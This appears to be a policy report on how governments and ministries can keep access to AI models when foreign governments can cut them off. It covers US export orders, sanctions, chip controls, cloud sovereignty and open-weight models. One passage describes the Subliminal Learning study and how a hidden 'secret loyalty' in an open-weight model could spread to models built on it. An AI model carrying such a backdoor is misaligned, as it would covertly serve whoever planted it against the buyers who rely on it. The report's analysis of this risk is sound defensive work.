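A future order might also be easier to sustain. In June, Americans lost access to the models too, which gave American companies a reason to complain. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information about users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes it did to comply with the order. If vendors can reliably identify foreigners, a government can cut them off without inconveniencing its own voters, and fewer people in Washington will press for the service to return.

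### Government approval for early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary review of models with strong hacking abilities. A developer can give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A classified test determines which models the review covers.

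The order expressly creates no licence requirement, and the Congressional Research Service noted that developers could decline to take part. HSF Kramer doubts that many would feel free to decline, since the government has shown that it can impose export controls overnight. Taking part does not guarantee protection either, because Anthropic had shown the government its models in advance and still received the letter. By 13 October the government had not published the detailed framework. Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear whether developers could share their models with foreign governments.

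Lutnick's annex of 26 June went further than a general ban because it let the US government choose customers by name. The annex concerned American organisations, but a similar list for foreign ones could affect a power struggle inside the buyer's country. The US government could approve a president's office and refuse the parliament or the supreme court, even if the vendor wanted to serve all three and its contract required it to.

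Early access to models can be uncertain, as Britain found in September. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. The institute had helped test Fable 5 and was evaluating Anthropic's new models in June when the order cut it off along with everyone else. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

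British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. A single omission was weak evidence of a policy, since Anthropic did not explain its decision and OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. But on 25 September it emerged that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It had asked both companies to hold models back from the British testers so it could first make sure American systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle (2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*).

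The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. Britain is one of America's closest allies and has perhaps the most capable public testing body in the world, so other countries can probably expect worse treatment. A buyer that relies on its own government's tests to find out whether a foreign model is safe also depends on the vendor's home government to allow them.

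### Sanctions against one customer

Sanctions apply to particular customers, unlike export controls, which apply to particular products. When the United States sanctions a person, American companies generally may not provide that person with goods or services. The prohibition binds all American vendors, so officials do not have to write to each one.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

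Microsoft said only that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. It did not make clear whether Microsoft or the court had disconnected Khan. Either way, Khan, who led the court's investigations, could not use Microsoft's products, while the court continued to use them.

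A few weeks before the report, Microsoft had promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. The promise would be useful against an order like the one Anthropic received, but it is less clear that it would help a single sanctioned official, since Microsoft could say it had not suspended the institution's services. In October 2025 Handelsblatt reported that the International Criminal Court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

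A second American vendor would not have helped Khan. After the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, in August 2025, he told Le Monde that he had lost his accounts with several American companies, including Amazon and PayPal. A faction would also want to stop judges and prosecutors more than anyone else. If the vendors' home government favoured the faction, it could cut off a judge who opposed the faction from every American AI service at once, while leaving the judge's court running normally.

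The law behind most American sanctions does not let the president restrict informational materials, which might be an obstacle to sanctions on AI services. According to the Harvard essay, a model's answers arguably count as informational materials. But American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the protection is uncertain.

Sanctions from outside the United States can also cause a cut-off. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state company Rosneft holds 49%. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging. Nayara protested that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It asked the Delhi High Court for an injunction and moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff.

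Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about a week after suspending them, and said it was in talks with the EU about keeping them running. Microsoft is American and Nayara is Indian, but Microsoft does a great deal of business in Europe through subsidiaries that EU sanctions bind directly. Nayara said Microsoft had acted on its own interpretation of those sanctions. If so, a vendor may cut off a customer because it fears breaking a third country's law, even if that country's authorities never ask it to.

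| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Karim Khan, 2025 | Nayara Energy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the restriction | United States | United States | European Union |
| Legal tool | Export control | Sanctions | Sanctions |
| Who lost service | Every user of two models | One official | One company |
| Would another American vendor have helped? | Yes | No | Perhaps, if it did little business in Europe |
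| Would a vendor from a third country have helped? | Yes | Yes, if it did not fear American penalties | Yes, if it did not fear European penalties |

Foreign companies often obey American sanctions voluntarily. The US government can sanction a company that gives significant help to someone on its sanctions list, and banks tend to avoid customers who take that risk. A Swiss email provider may accept that risk, but an AI vendor that depends on American investors, customers or cloud services might not.

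A foreign government's ability to cut off a customer can sometimes protect the customer's country. If a faction seized a European interior ministry and used American models to plan arrests, the US government could order every American vendor to stop serving the ministry. The vendors would then have a legal duty to refuse, which might be firmer than their own ethical commitments. This protection would work only if the US government opposed the faction and the faction had no good local models.

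### The argument over a "kill switch"

Europeans were already worried about an American "kill switch" for their digital services before the cut-off in June 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), some experts wanted to decouple from American companies, while most national governments pointed to the lack of local alternatives. The cut-off strengthened the supporters of decoupling. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires".

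Roberto Viola, the European Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington in late June to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he came home without one, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). The EU did receive informal assurances that membership would not oblige it to copy American export controls on chips. Leaders had also discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for allies at the G7 summit that month, but Reiners writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.

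Reiners nevertheless thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown. In his view, the administration issued the June order hastily in response to a reported jailbreak and had no other tool to use. If the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without ordering America's most profitable companies to stop serving their customers. The administration also knows that buyers who lose access look elsewhere. It relaxed controls on some Nvidia chips for China in 2025 partly so that Huawei would not take the market. Christakis similarly argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the cut-off may have been misguided or disproportionate but was not a deliberate move against Europe.

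They are probably right about the motive. The order applied to every country, including the United States, so it would have been a poor way to threaten the EU. The government also had good reason to end it quickly, since a long ban on a leading model might have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry.

But the motive in June matters less to a buyer planning for the worst. Before the order, many lawyers would have said that the government could not stop a foreigner from using a model over the internet. The order showed that it could do so within hours and that the vendor would comply. Reiners's argument about cost also applies mainly to large cut-offs. American companies would lose a lot of money if the government switched off a whole country's AI, but almost none if it cut off one prosecutor or ministry. A government captured by a faction may also care less about its companies'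 revenue than an ordinary one does.

Reiners wants the United States to guarantee access, and he warns that otherwise Europeans may turn to cheap Chinese models that they can download and run themselves. There is some evidence that buyers are already switching. Lawfare reported that Chinese open-weight models had grown from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Price probably explains much of that growth, and most of it cannot have been a reaction to a cut-off in June. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly software developers, who switch models far more easily than governments do.

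The US State Department argues that countries should not try to build their own AI. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, calls the idea that every country needs its own computers, data and models "backward and counterproductive". If forty governments each pay for a national champion, he argues, they will get forty small companies copying last year's technology in markets too small to support them. He says they would do better to buy the best technology from trusted partners and build something new on top of it. He gives the example of the United States, which had no large manufacturer of 5G network equipment, so its companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI.

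Helberg's economic argument has some merit, especially for small countries, because a weak domestic model that officials refuse to use gives a state no protection. But he mainly criticizes the United Nations, and he does not mention the June order or offer the guarantee that Viola asked for. His 5G example also overlooks how quickly an AI cutoff can take effect. If a European manufacturer stops supplying American phone companies, the masts they have already installed keep working, at least until they need repairs or new software, but a ministry that reaches an American model over the internet loses access as soon as the vendor closes the connection.

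## How independent are the AI developers outside the United States?

A ministry that fears losing access to American AI has only a few developers outside the United States to choose from. The strongest are in China. Mistral in France and smaller companies in Canada, South Korea and the Gulf are some way behind. Most of these developers rely on chips that the United States can withhold, and some built their models partly from another developer's models.

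### How far behind they are

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. It combined many tests into one scale, then measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score. The delay ranged from four to fourteen months.

The size of the gap between the best American and Chinese models depends on how it is measured. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used votes from people who compared two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. But in September 2025 the US government's testing body, CAISI, found that the best American model it tried solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's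 best. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, so its choice of tests deserves some caution. The two results are compatible, because most people can't tell two good chat answers apart, while a long programming task exposes small weaknesses. A ministry might therefore treat the leading Chinese models as equals for help with letters, but probably not for defending computer networks.

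These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) reports that by August 2026, several Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were competing near the frontier. But public comparisons leave out models that American companies share with only a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so the American lead is probably larger than those comparisons show.

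European and Canadian developers are further behind. When Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, it compared the model with open-weight Chinese models, not with the best closed American ones. Mistral Large 3 debuted sixth among open-weight models in a popular ranking based on users' votes. According to Marchandon, Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, said in June 2026 that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left in that field. Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models to businesses, compared its Command A model of March 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then ten months old. Cohere had designed Command A to run cheaply on two chips, so a ranking by ability alone understates its value.

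How much the lag matters depends on the job. A foreign model that checks arrest warrants has to apply the law correctly, but it may not need to be as capable as the model that drafts them. However, a faction with a stronger model could use it to search for wording that the weaker one accepts.

The choice of vendors may grow. The British think tank Chatham House expects military spending and fear of dependence to help developers in smaller markets. It also thinks investors may tire of paying for the most advanced models and turn to cheaper ones that are good enough, which would suit countries with less money. It describes these forecasts as speculative. The US and China still have most of the research, investment and computing power.

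### How Washington can control a chip made in Taiwan

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips, and factories in Asia, mainly TSMC's in Taiwan, make them. Mistral's technology chief, Timothée Lacroix, said of these chips in June, "Today, there is no equivalent in Europe" (Gerut, 2026, *‘Getting control where we can’*).

Suppose a Paris company orders Nvidia chips, and TSMC's factory in Taiwan sends them straight to France. The chips never enter the United States, but American law still covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which controls some goods made abroad because their makers used US technology. For AI chips, an exporter has to work through four questions:

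1. Is the chip powerful enough? The rule applies above set levels of performance, which Nvidia's leading data-centre chips exceed.
2. Did American technology produce it? The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory or its main equipment is. Engineers design Nvidia's chips with American software, and TSMC makes them partly on American machines.
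3. Is the destination within the rule? For advanced AI chips, every country is.
4. Does this country, buyer or use require a licence? A French company that buys for ordinary purposes in France does not need one. A Chinese company's Paris branch does.

The last answer follows from guidance that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May 2026. Under that guidance, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence wherever it receives the chips (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026, on the law firm Holland & Knight's blog).

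The Paris company doesn't need a licence now, but its chips remain subject to American export law, and the Commerce Department could start requiring licences for French buyers by publishing a new rule. It could also single out one buyer by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. Such a letter would have a firmer legal basis than the June order, because shipping a chip is clearly an export, while lawyers may disagree about whether answering a prompt is.

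This power works slowly because chips the Paris company has already installed would keep running, although the US could restrict repairs, software updates and resale. The company would fall behind over a few years as its competitors bought newer chips.

The Chinese company Huawei experienced this in 2020, when the US extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped supplying it that September, even though neither company was American. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because of the rule and partly because it had sold one of its phone brands. It later returned to making advanced phones, using chips from a Chinese factory.

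A European chip design would still leave AI developers exposed to American control if the factory used American machines. Chinese chips may do the same. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in breach of American export rules, and that companies using them risked penalties. A laboratory in Hangzhou can ignore that warning, but a Paris cloud company with American customers and banks would find it much harder.

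### The rule of November 2026

The United States introduced controls on AI chips to slow China's military modernisation, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The controls restricted shipments, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries over the internet, and the controls did not clearly cover such rentals, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

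An interim final rule on such arrangements took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. The department can still change the rule after a public consultation that runs until 19 January 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule's main requirement is that a supplier must get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

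The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips, so a Chinese company would exceed the threshold long before it could train a leading model. A company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

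The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A Malaysian data centre company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor does not need, which could leave even more of the world's computing power with American operators.

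The licence requirement also covers chips that data centres already have. An operator that has served only European customers needs a licence if it starts renting chips to Alibaba above the threshold, even though the chips don't move. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

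The department thus controls remote access by placing conditions on the chips, which it clearly has the power to regulate, and doesn't have to argue that remote access is an export. But Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable, so parts of the rule may end up in court.

Washington can therefore worsen the service a European ministry gets from a Chinese vendor, or even drive the vendor out of Europe, without ordering the vendor to do anything. A Paris data centre that wants more American chips may have to turn the vendor away. The rule does not seem to stop a French company from downloading Alibaba's Qwen model and running it for French customers, because the computing power would not be for Alibaba.

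American policy has moved in both directions. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. The November rule also formally abolished a control on the export of some AI models' weights, which the previous administration had created and the current one had declined to enforce. A buyer in Europe can't predict from these changes which chips its vendors will be able to get in three years.

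### What Pax Silica adds

Other countries also have some control over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Washington would need help from the Dutch and South Korean governments to apply some kinds of pressure if they made their own decisions, but if they all followed Washington, a buyer would in effect be dealing with a single government.

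The American-led alliance Pax Silica could bring such countries together. The United States held its first summit on 12 December 2025, with participants including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain (Digital Policy Alert, *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*). In June 2026 the European Commission signed the alliance's declaration on behalf of the EU, promising to work with partners on AI and supply chain security (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*). By then the alliance expected to have 24 members, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

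Paulic reports in *EU member states set to authorise Commission* that the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to make its own rules. France was still among the sceptics, and according to Tao it described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". France and several other member states asked whether membership might limit the EU's freedom over export controls, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Ding Chun, a specialist on Europe at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned in Tao's article that Europe might face American extraterritorial constraints on chips. Those constraints exist, but they come from the foreign direct product rule, which applied to European buyers before the EU signed the declaration.

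A separate trade agreement may tie Europe more closely to American chips than the declaration does. Newswav reports that the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion worth. The Trump administration also has a programme to export the whole range of American AI technology, from data centres to applications, but GPPi found that it was still in its early stages after a year.

In November 2026 the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A few days later, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a new declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

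The members seem more likely to act together against a Chinese vendor than against a European one. In 2023 the Dutch government restricted some of ASML's exports to China after pressure from Washington. It would have far less reason to help Washington punish Mistral, whose largest outside shareholder is ASML. The US also needs ASML's machines to make its own chips, so a serious dispute would hurt both sides.

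### Five vendors and the governments that can stop them

The table compares three kinds of foreign vendor with one American laboratory. The investors are those publicly known by the end of 2025.

| Vendor | Incorporation | Main investors | Chips | Cloud hosts | Largest market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | ASML, American venture funds, Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance | Nvidia | Its own sites in France; American clouds also sell its models | Europe |
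| Cohere | Canada | Canadian funds, Nvidia, AMD, Oracle, Salesforce | Nvidia, AMD | American clouds, including one with a site in Ontario | North America |
| DeepSeek | China | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Nvidia, with support for Huawei's | Its own machines in China | China |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Cayman Islands, with headquarters in China | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | Nvidia, some of them rented abroad; its own designs | Alibaba Cloud | China |
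| Anthropic | United States | Amazon, Google, American funds | Amazon, Google, Nvidia | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | United States |

A government could stop a vendor's service quickly by giving orders to the company, its staff or its hosting providers, or slowly by denying it new chips. The count below assumes that Mistral serves the buyer from its own servers in France, Cohere from an American cloud, and the two Chinese vendors from China. It excludes investors because minority shareholders can rarely stop a service.

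| Vendor | Could stop the service within days | Could only deny new chips | Governments in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | 4 |
| Cohere | Canada, United States | Taiwan, South Korea | 4 |
| DeepSeek | China | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | 4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | China | United States, Taiwan, South Korea | 4 |
| Anthropic | United States | Taiwan, South Korea | 3 |

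A buyer with contracts with Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral effectively has three independent suppliers if a government suddenly cuts off access. The United States could stop both Anthropic and Cohere, China could stop both DeepSeek and Qwen, and Mistral is the third. In a long chip shortage imposed by the United States, the buyer effectively has one supplier, because all five vendors could be affected, or perhaps two if Chinese factories can make enough good chips for the Chinese vendors. Both figures depend on judgement. For example, Washington might also threaten Mistral's banks with sanctions, which could work within weeks and reduce the first figure to two.

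Mistral's independence from the United States depends heavily on where its models run. Gerut reported that the company was due to have 50 megawatts of its own computing capacity by the summer of 2026. But if a ministry buys Mistral's model through Microsoft's cloud, the United States can cut off that service as quickly as it could Anthropic's. American companies control 70% of the European cloud market, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s cloud dependency is a political risk, not just a technical one*. The Commission awarded four contracts for "sovereign" cloud services in April 2026, but one winner relied on a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google.

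The number of independent vendors also depends on where the buyer is. Mistral is foreign to a German ministry, so a faction in Berlin would struggle to command it. But a faction in Paris could take Mistral over, leaving a French ministry with only suppliers that the American or Chinese government can stop. Cohere would become a real third option for France if it served the ministry from machines that no American company ran, although many of its staff work in the United States.

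### Models with the same ancestors

Vendors under separate governments may still sell related models. A developer can train its model on the answers of another developer's model, which is called distillation, or start from weights that another developer has published.

AI developers outside the United States often rely on other companies' models. In February 2026 Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, said that the three had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of these. In Abu Dhabi, a university and the technology group G42 built their 2025 model, K2 Think, on Alibaba's Qwen. In January 2026 the South Korean government dropped Naver from a contest to build a national AI model because Naver had used a part of Qwen that processes images.

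Shared ancestry matters most if someone has tampered with the original model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it generate number sequences that did not mention owls. A second model trained on those numbers began to prefer owls too. This worked when both models started from the same weights, but usually not when they came from different families. A secret loyalty in a popular open-weight model might therefore spread to models that developers in other countries build on it. It would be less likely to spread this way from Claude to DeepSeek, although a model trained on another's answers can still copy behaviour that those answers show openly.

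Even unrelated models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random on a four-option test would produce a match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but the most accurate models also tended to make similar errors when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve.

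A buyer that picks the best model from each country may therefore get the models whose errors overlap most. Suppose a ministry asks three models whether an order is lawful, and each wrongly approves an unlawful order 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority approves it 2.8% of the time. If half of each model's errors come from a flaw that all three share, a majority approves it 5.8% of the time. All three approve it 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent, so requiring unanimity hardly helps.

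The studies probably overstate the problem somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if a test's answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. The tests also consisted mostly of exam questions, not unlawful orders, and models from different countries may disagree more about politics. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked models to describe controversial political figures and found that Western and Chinese models judged them differently. Such differences could help a ministry that wants a second opinion on an order to arrest the opposition, but a Chinese model might be more likely than a Western one to approve it.

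### What buyers are doing

ChapsVision is one of the European companies that told Reuters in June that they mix vendors. It uses models from Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and has won government contracts in France and Germany to replace the American company Palantir. The company said sovereignty meant having a credible alternative ready if a key service was cut. By the count used above, it has four vendors and three separate suppliers, about as many as a buyer can get at present.

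Some companies have less variety than their lists of vendors suggest. Renault told Reuters that it was not yet using DeepSeek "in a meaningful way", so its other vendors matter more. Siemens named DeepSeek, Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron among the models it uses. Nvidia built one branch of the large Nemotron family, released in July 2025, by training Qwen's weights on DeepSeek's answers. A company that used that branch alongside Qwen and DeepSeek would have a good chance of meeting the same flaw in all three.

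None of these companies wants to avoid foreign technology altogether. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens's digital industries business, said people often confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency, which he called "absolutely not the way to do it". Orange says it can run any open-weight model on its own equipment, and compares this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. Price is also pushing companies towards open-weight models, because software agents process so much text that the companies' bills are rising quickly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that European authorities have begun to examine the Chinese models companies are adopting.

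Chatham House advises companies to keep back-up systems and rehearse a sudden loss of foreign technology. It also warns of "sovereignty-washing", in which large vendors use artificial legal separations to present their usual products as local. A ministry could test for this by disconnecting every vendor that one government can stop, including the cloud hosts behind vendors with foreign names, and trying to work for a day with what is left.

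## Can a buyer hold a foreign model so that no other government can cut it off or read its data?

If a ministry downloads a foreign model's weights and runs them on its own machines, no foreign government can use the model's maker to read the ministry's prompts or switch the model off. But the leading American developers don't release the weights of their best models. This arrangement also leaves the maker unable to cut off a faction that takes over the ministry. Most buyers use weaker arrangements, which remove only some of a captor's powers.

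### Local servers, legal promises and customer-held keys

Keeping the vendor's servers in the buyer's own region gives the least protection. In early 2025 Microsoft finished a project that lets business and government customers in Europe keep their data for its main cloud services in the region. Police elsewhere can no longer seize the machines. But the US CLOUD Act covers data that an American company controls anywhere, and the company's head office can stop a server in Dublin as easily as one in Virginia. The machines are also within easier reach of the buyer's own police, which helps a domestic faction.

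Microsoft's 2025 promise to fight any order to suspend its European cloud services would at best delay a cutoff. The company said the promise would bind the American parent as well as its subsidiaries, and a board of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. It cited four lawsuits it had brought against the Obama administration as evidence of its resolve. But a lawsuit helps customers only if a court suspends the order before the vendor has to obey it. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June letter, while Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after the company sued. Microsoft's promise also might not apply to an order against a single AI model, because it concerns orders to suspend cloud operations.

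Customers can also encrypt their stored files with keys they hold themselves, so if an American court demands the files, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted text. But the server has to decrypt a prompt before the model can answer it, and a vendor under orders could copy it at that point. Holding the keys doesn't prevent a cut-off either, because the vendor can still stop the service.

### Processing in sealed hardware

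"Confidential computing" is meant to protect data while a server is working on it. It seals off part of the machine from everyone else, including the company that runs it:

1. The processor encrypts everything in the sealed area's memory, so the server's administrators see only scrambled data.
2. The chip produces a report that identifies the software inside the sealed area, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
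3. The buyer's computer checks the report, and only then sends the key that unlocks the data.

Microsoft says this prevents it from accessing customers' data. The buyer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American, and anyone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed equipment costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the sealed areas of Intel and AMD chips. A foreign government would struggle to do this to a server in the ministry's basement, but a faction that had seized the building would have enough time to do it.

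The chip's report can also include a fingerprint of the model's weights, which changes if anyone retrains the model. Sealed hardware can therefore reveal an altered model as well as hide the buyer's data, but it doesn't stop the vendor from withdrawing the service.

### A local company that runs foreign software

A locally owned operator can protect a buyer against sudden cut-offs. The best-known example is S3NS, a French company that runs Google's cloud software. The defence company Thales owns most of its shares and Google probably owns about 20%, according to Patience (2026), in *S3NS & Sovereignty*. S3NS's main service, PREMI3NS, runs on separate machines that Google's staff cannot access. In December 2025 France's cybersecurity agency certified the service under its SecNumCloud standard, which has 276 requirements. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted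 cloud offering* emphasises that the standard protects against other countries' extraterritorial laws.

An American court could not get S3NS's data by ordering Google to hand it over, and S3NS says it would reject a direct request. Software that S3NS has already installed should keep running if the US government orders Google to stop helping. But Google writes that software and delivers new services for it every quarter. Without Google's security fixes, the system would become steadily easier to attack.

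New services used to reach customers about six months after Google delivered them, and S3NS expects to cut the delay to about one month. Customers will get newer software, but S3NS and the French agency will have less time to find anything hidden in it.

In March 2026, S3NS had little to offer a buyer that wanted a foreign AI model. Customers could rent Nvidia chips and install models themselves, according to Patience, whose firm works for many technology companies. S3NS planned to add a catalogue of open models in the second half of the year and Google's Gemini at some later date. It could protect a buyer's data from Washington, but it did not yet offer the kind of model that Washington restricted in June.

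According to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud*, Thales is building a second site in Germany with the same technology, and the site should open to all customers by the end of 2026. Microsoft has similar arrangements with Bleu, owned by Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini, and with Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP.

A local operator is more exposed to a domestic faction than an American operator is. The French state owns about a quarter of Thales, which controls S3NS, so a faction in Paris would find S3NS far easier to command than Google. A German ministry would be safer from a faction in Berlin if it used the French site than if it used a German one.

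### Deposited code and weights

A vendor can leave a copy of its product with someone outside its home country, who releases it if the vendor can no longer provide the service. Microsoft said in 2025 that it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if a court made it suspend its services. Fortune reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would make these arrangements "if we ever find ourselves losing". Customers might be without service while the partners learned to run the code. Microsoft also didn't mention the weights of AI models in its pledge, and the partners couldn't use the code to answer prompts without them.

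A vendor could deposit weights in the same way, perhaps with a Swiss court or bank. It would have to do so before a dispute began, because the US government could forbid the export. The holder would also need the right to release the weights without asking the vendor, since the government could order the vendor to refuse. Few vendors would want to do this, because the weights are among their most valuable assets and a single leak would give them to every competitor.

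The Pentagon had something close to this with Claude, which Anthropic could not shut down during their dispute. A foreign ministry would have much less bargaining power.

### Open-weight models as insurance

A buyer can keep an open-weight model without the vendor's agreement, because neither the vendor nor its government can delete files on the buyer's own disks. The AI investor Xiaoyin Qu has argued that European companies could stay in control by running Chinese models on their own chips and training them further on their own data, according to The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*.

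The Decoder calls this exchanging one dependence for another, because Chinese developers could attach new licences to their models or stop publishing the best ones. This is a real risk for future versions but a much smaller one for models already published. Mistral and Alibaba have released many models under the Apache licence, which describes its permission as perpetual and irrevocable.

A foreign government or developer can still deny the ministry several things:

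- **Updates.** Anthropic could add a new filter to Fable 5, but a ministry with a downloaded model would have to fix its weaknesses itself.
- **Support.** If the model fails in an unusual way, the people who trained it may not answer the ministry's calls.
- **New versions.** Open-weight models already trail the best closed ones, and a ministry that could get no new ones would fall further behind every month.
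- **Chips.** Installed chips eventually wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and the ministry couldn't replace them, it would have 59% left after five years.

Large models also need expensive equipment. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. S3NS rents H100 chips in groups of eight, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a ministry would need a second group just to load the model. A ministry that downloads the weights without buying the machines cannot run the model in an emergency.

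The table shows what each arrangement does against the government of the vendor's home country.

| Arrangement | Reading the buyer's data | Sudden cut-off | Altering the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local servers | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |
| Promise to fight orders | Delayed at best | Delayed at best | Still possible |
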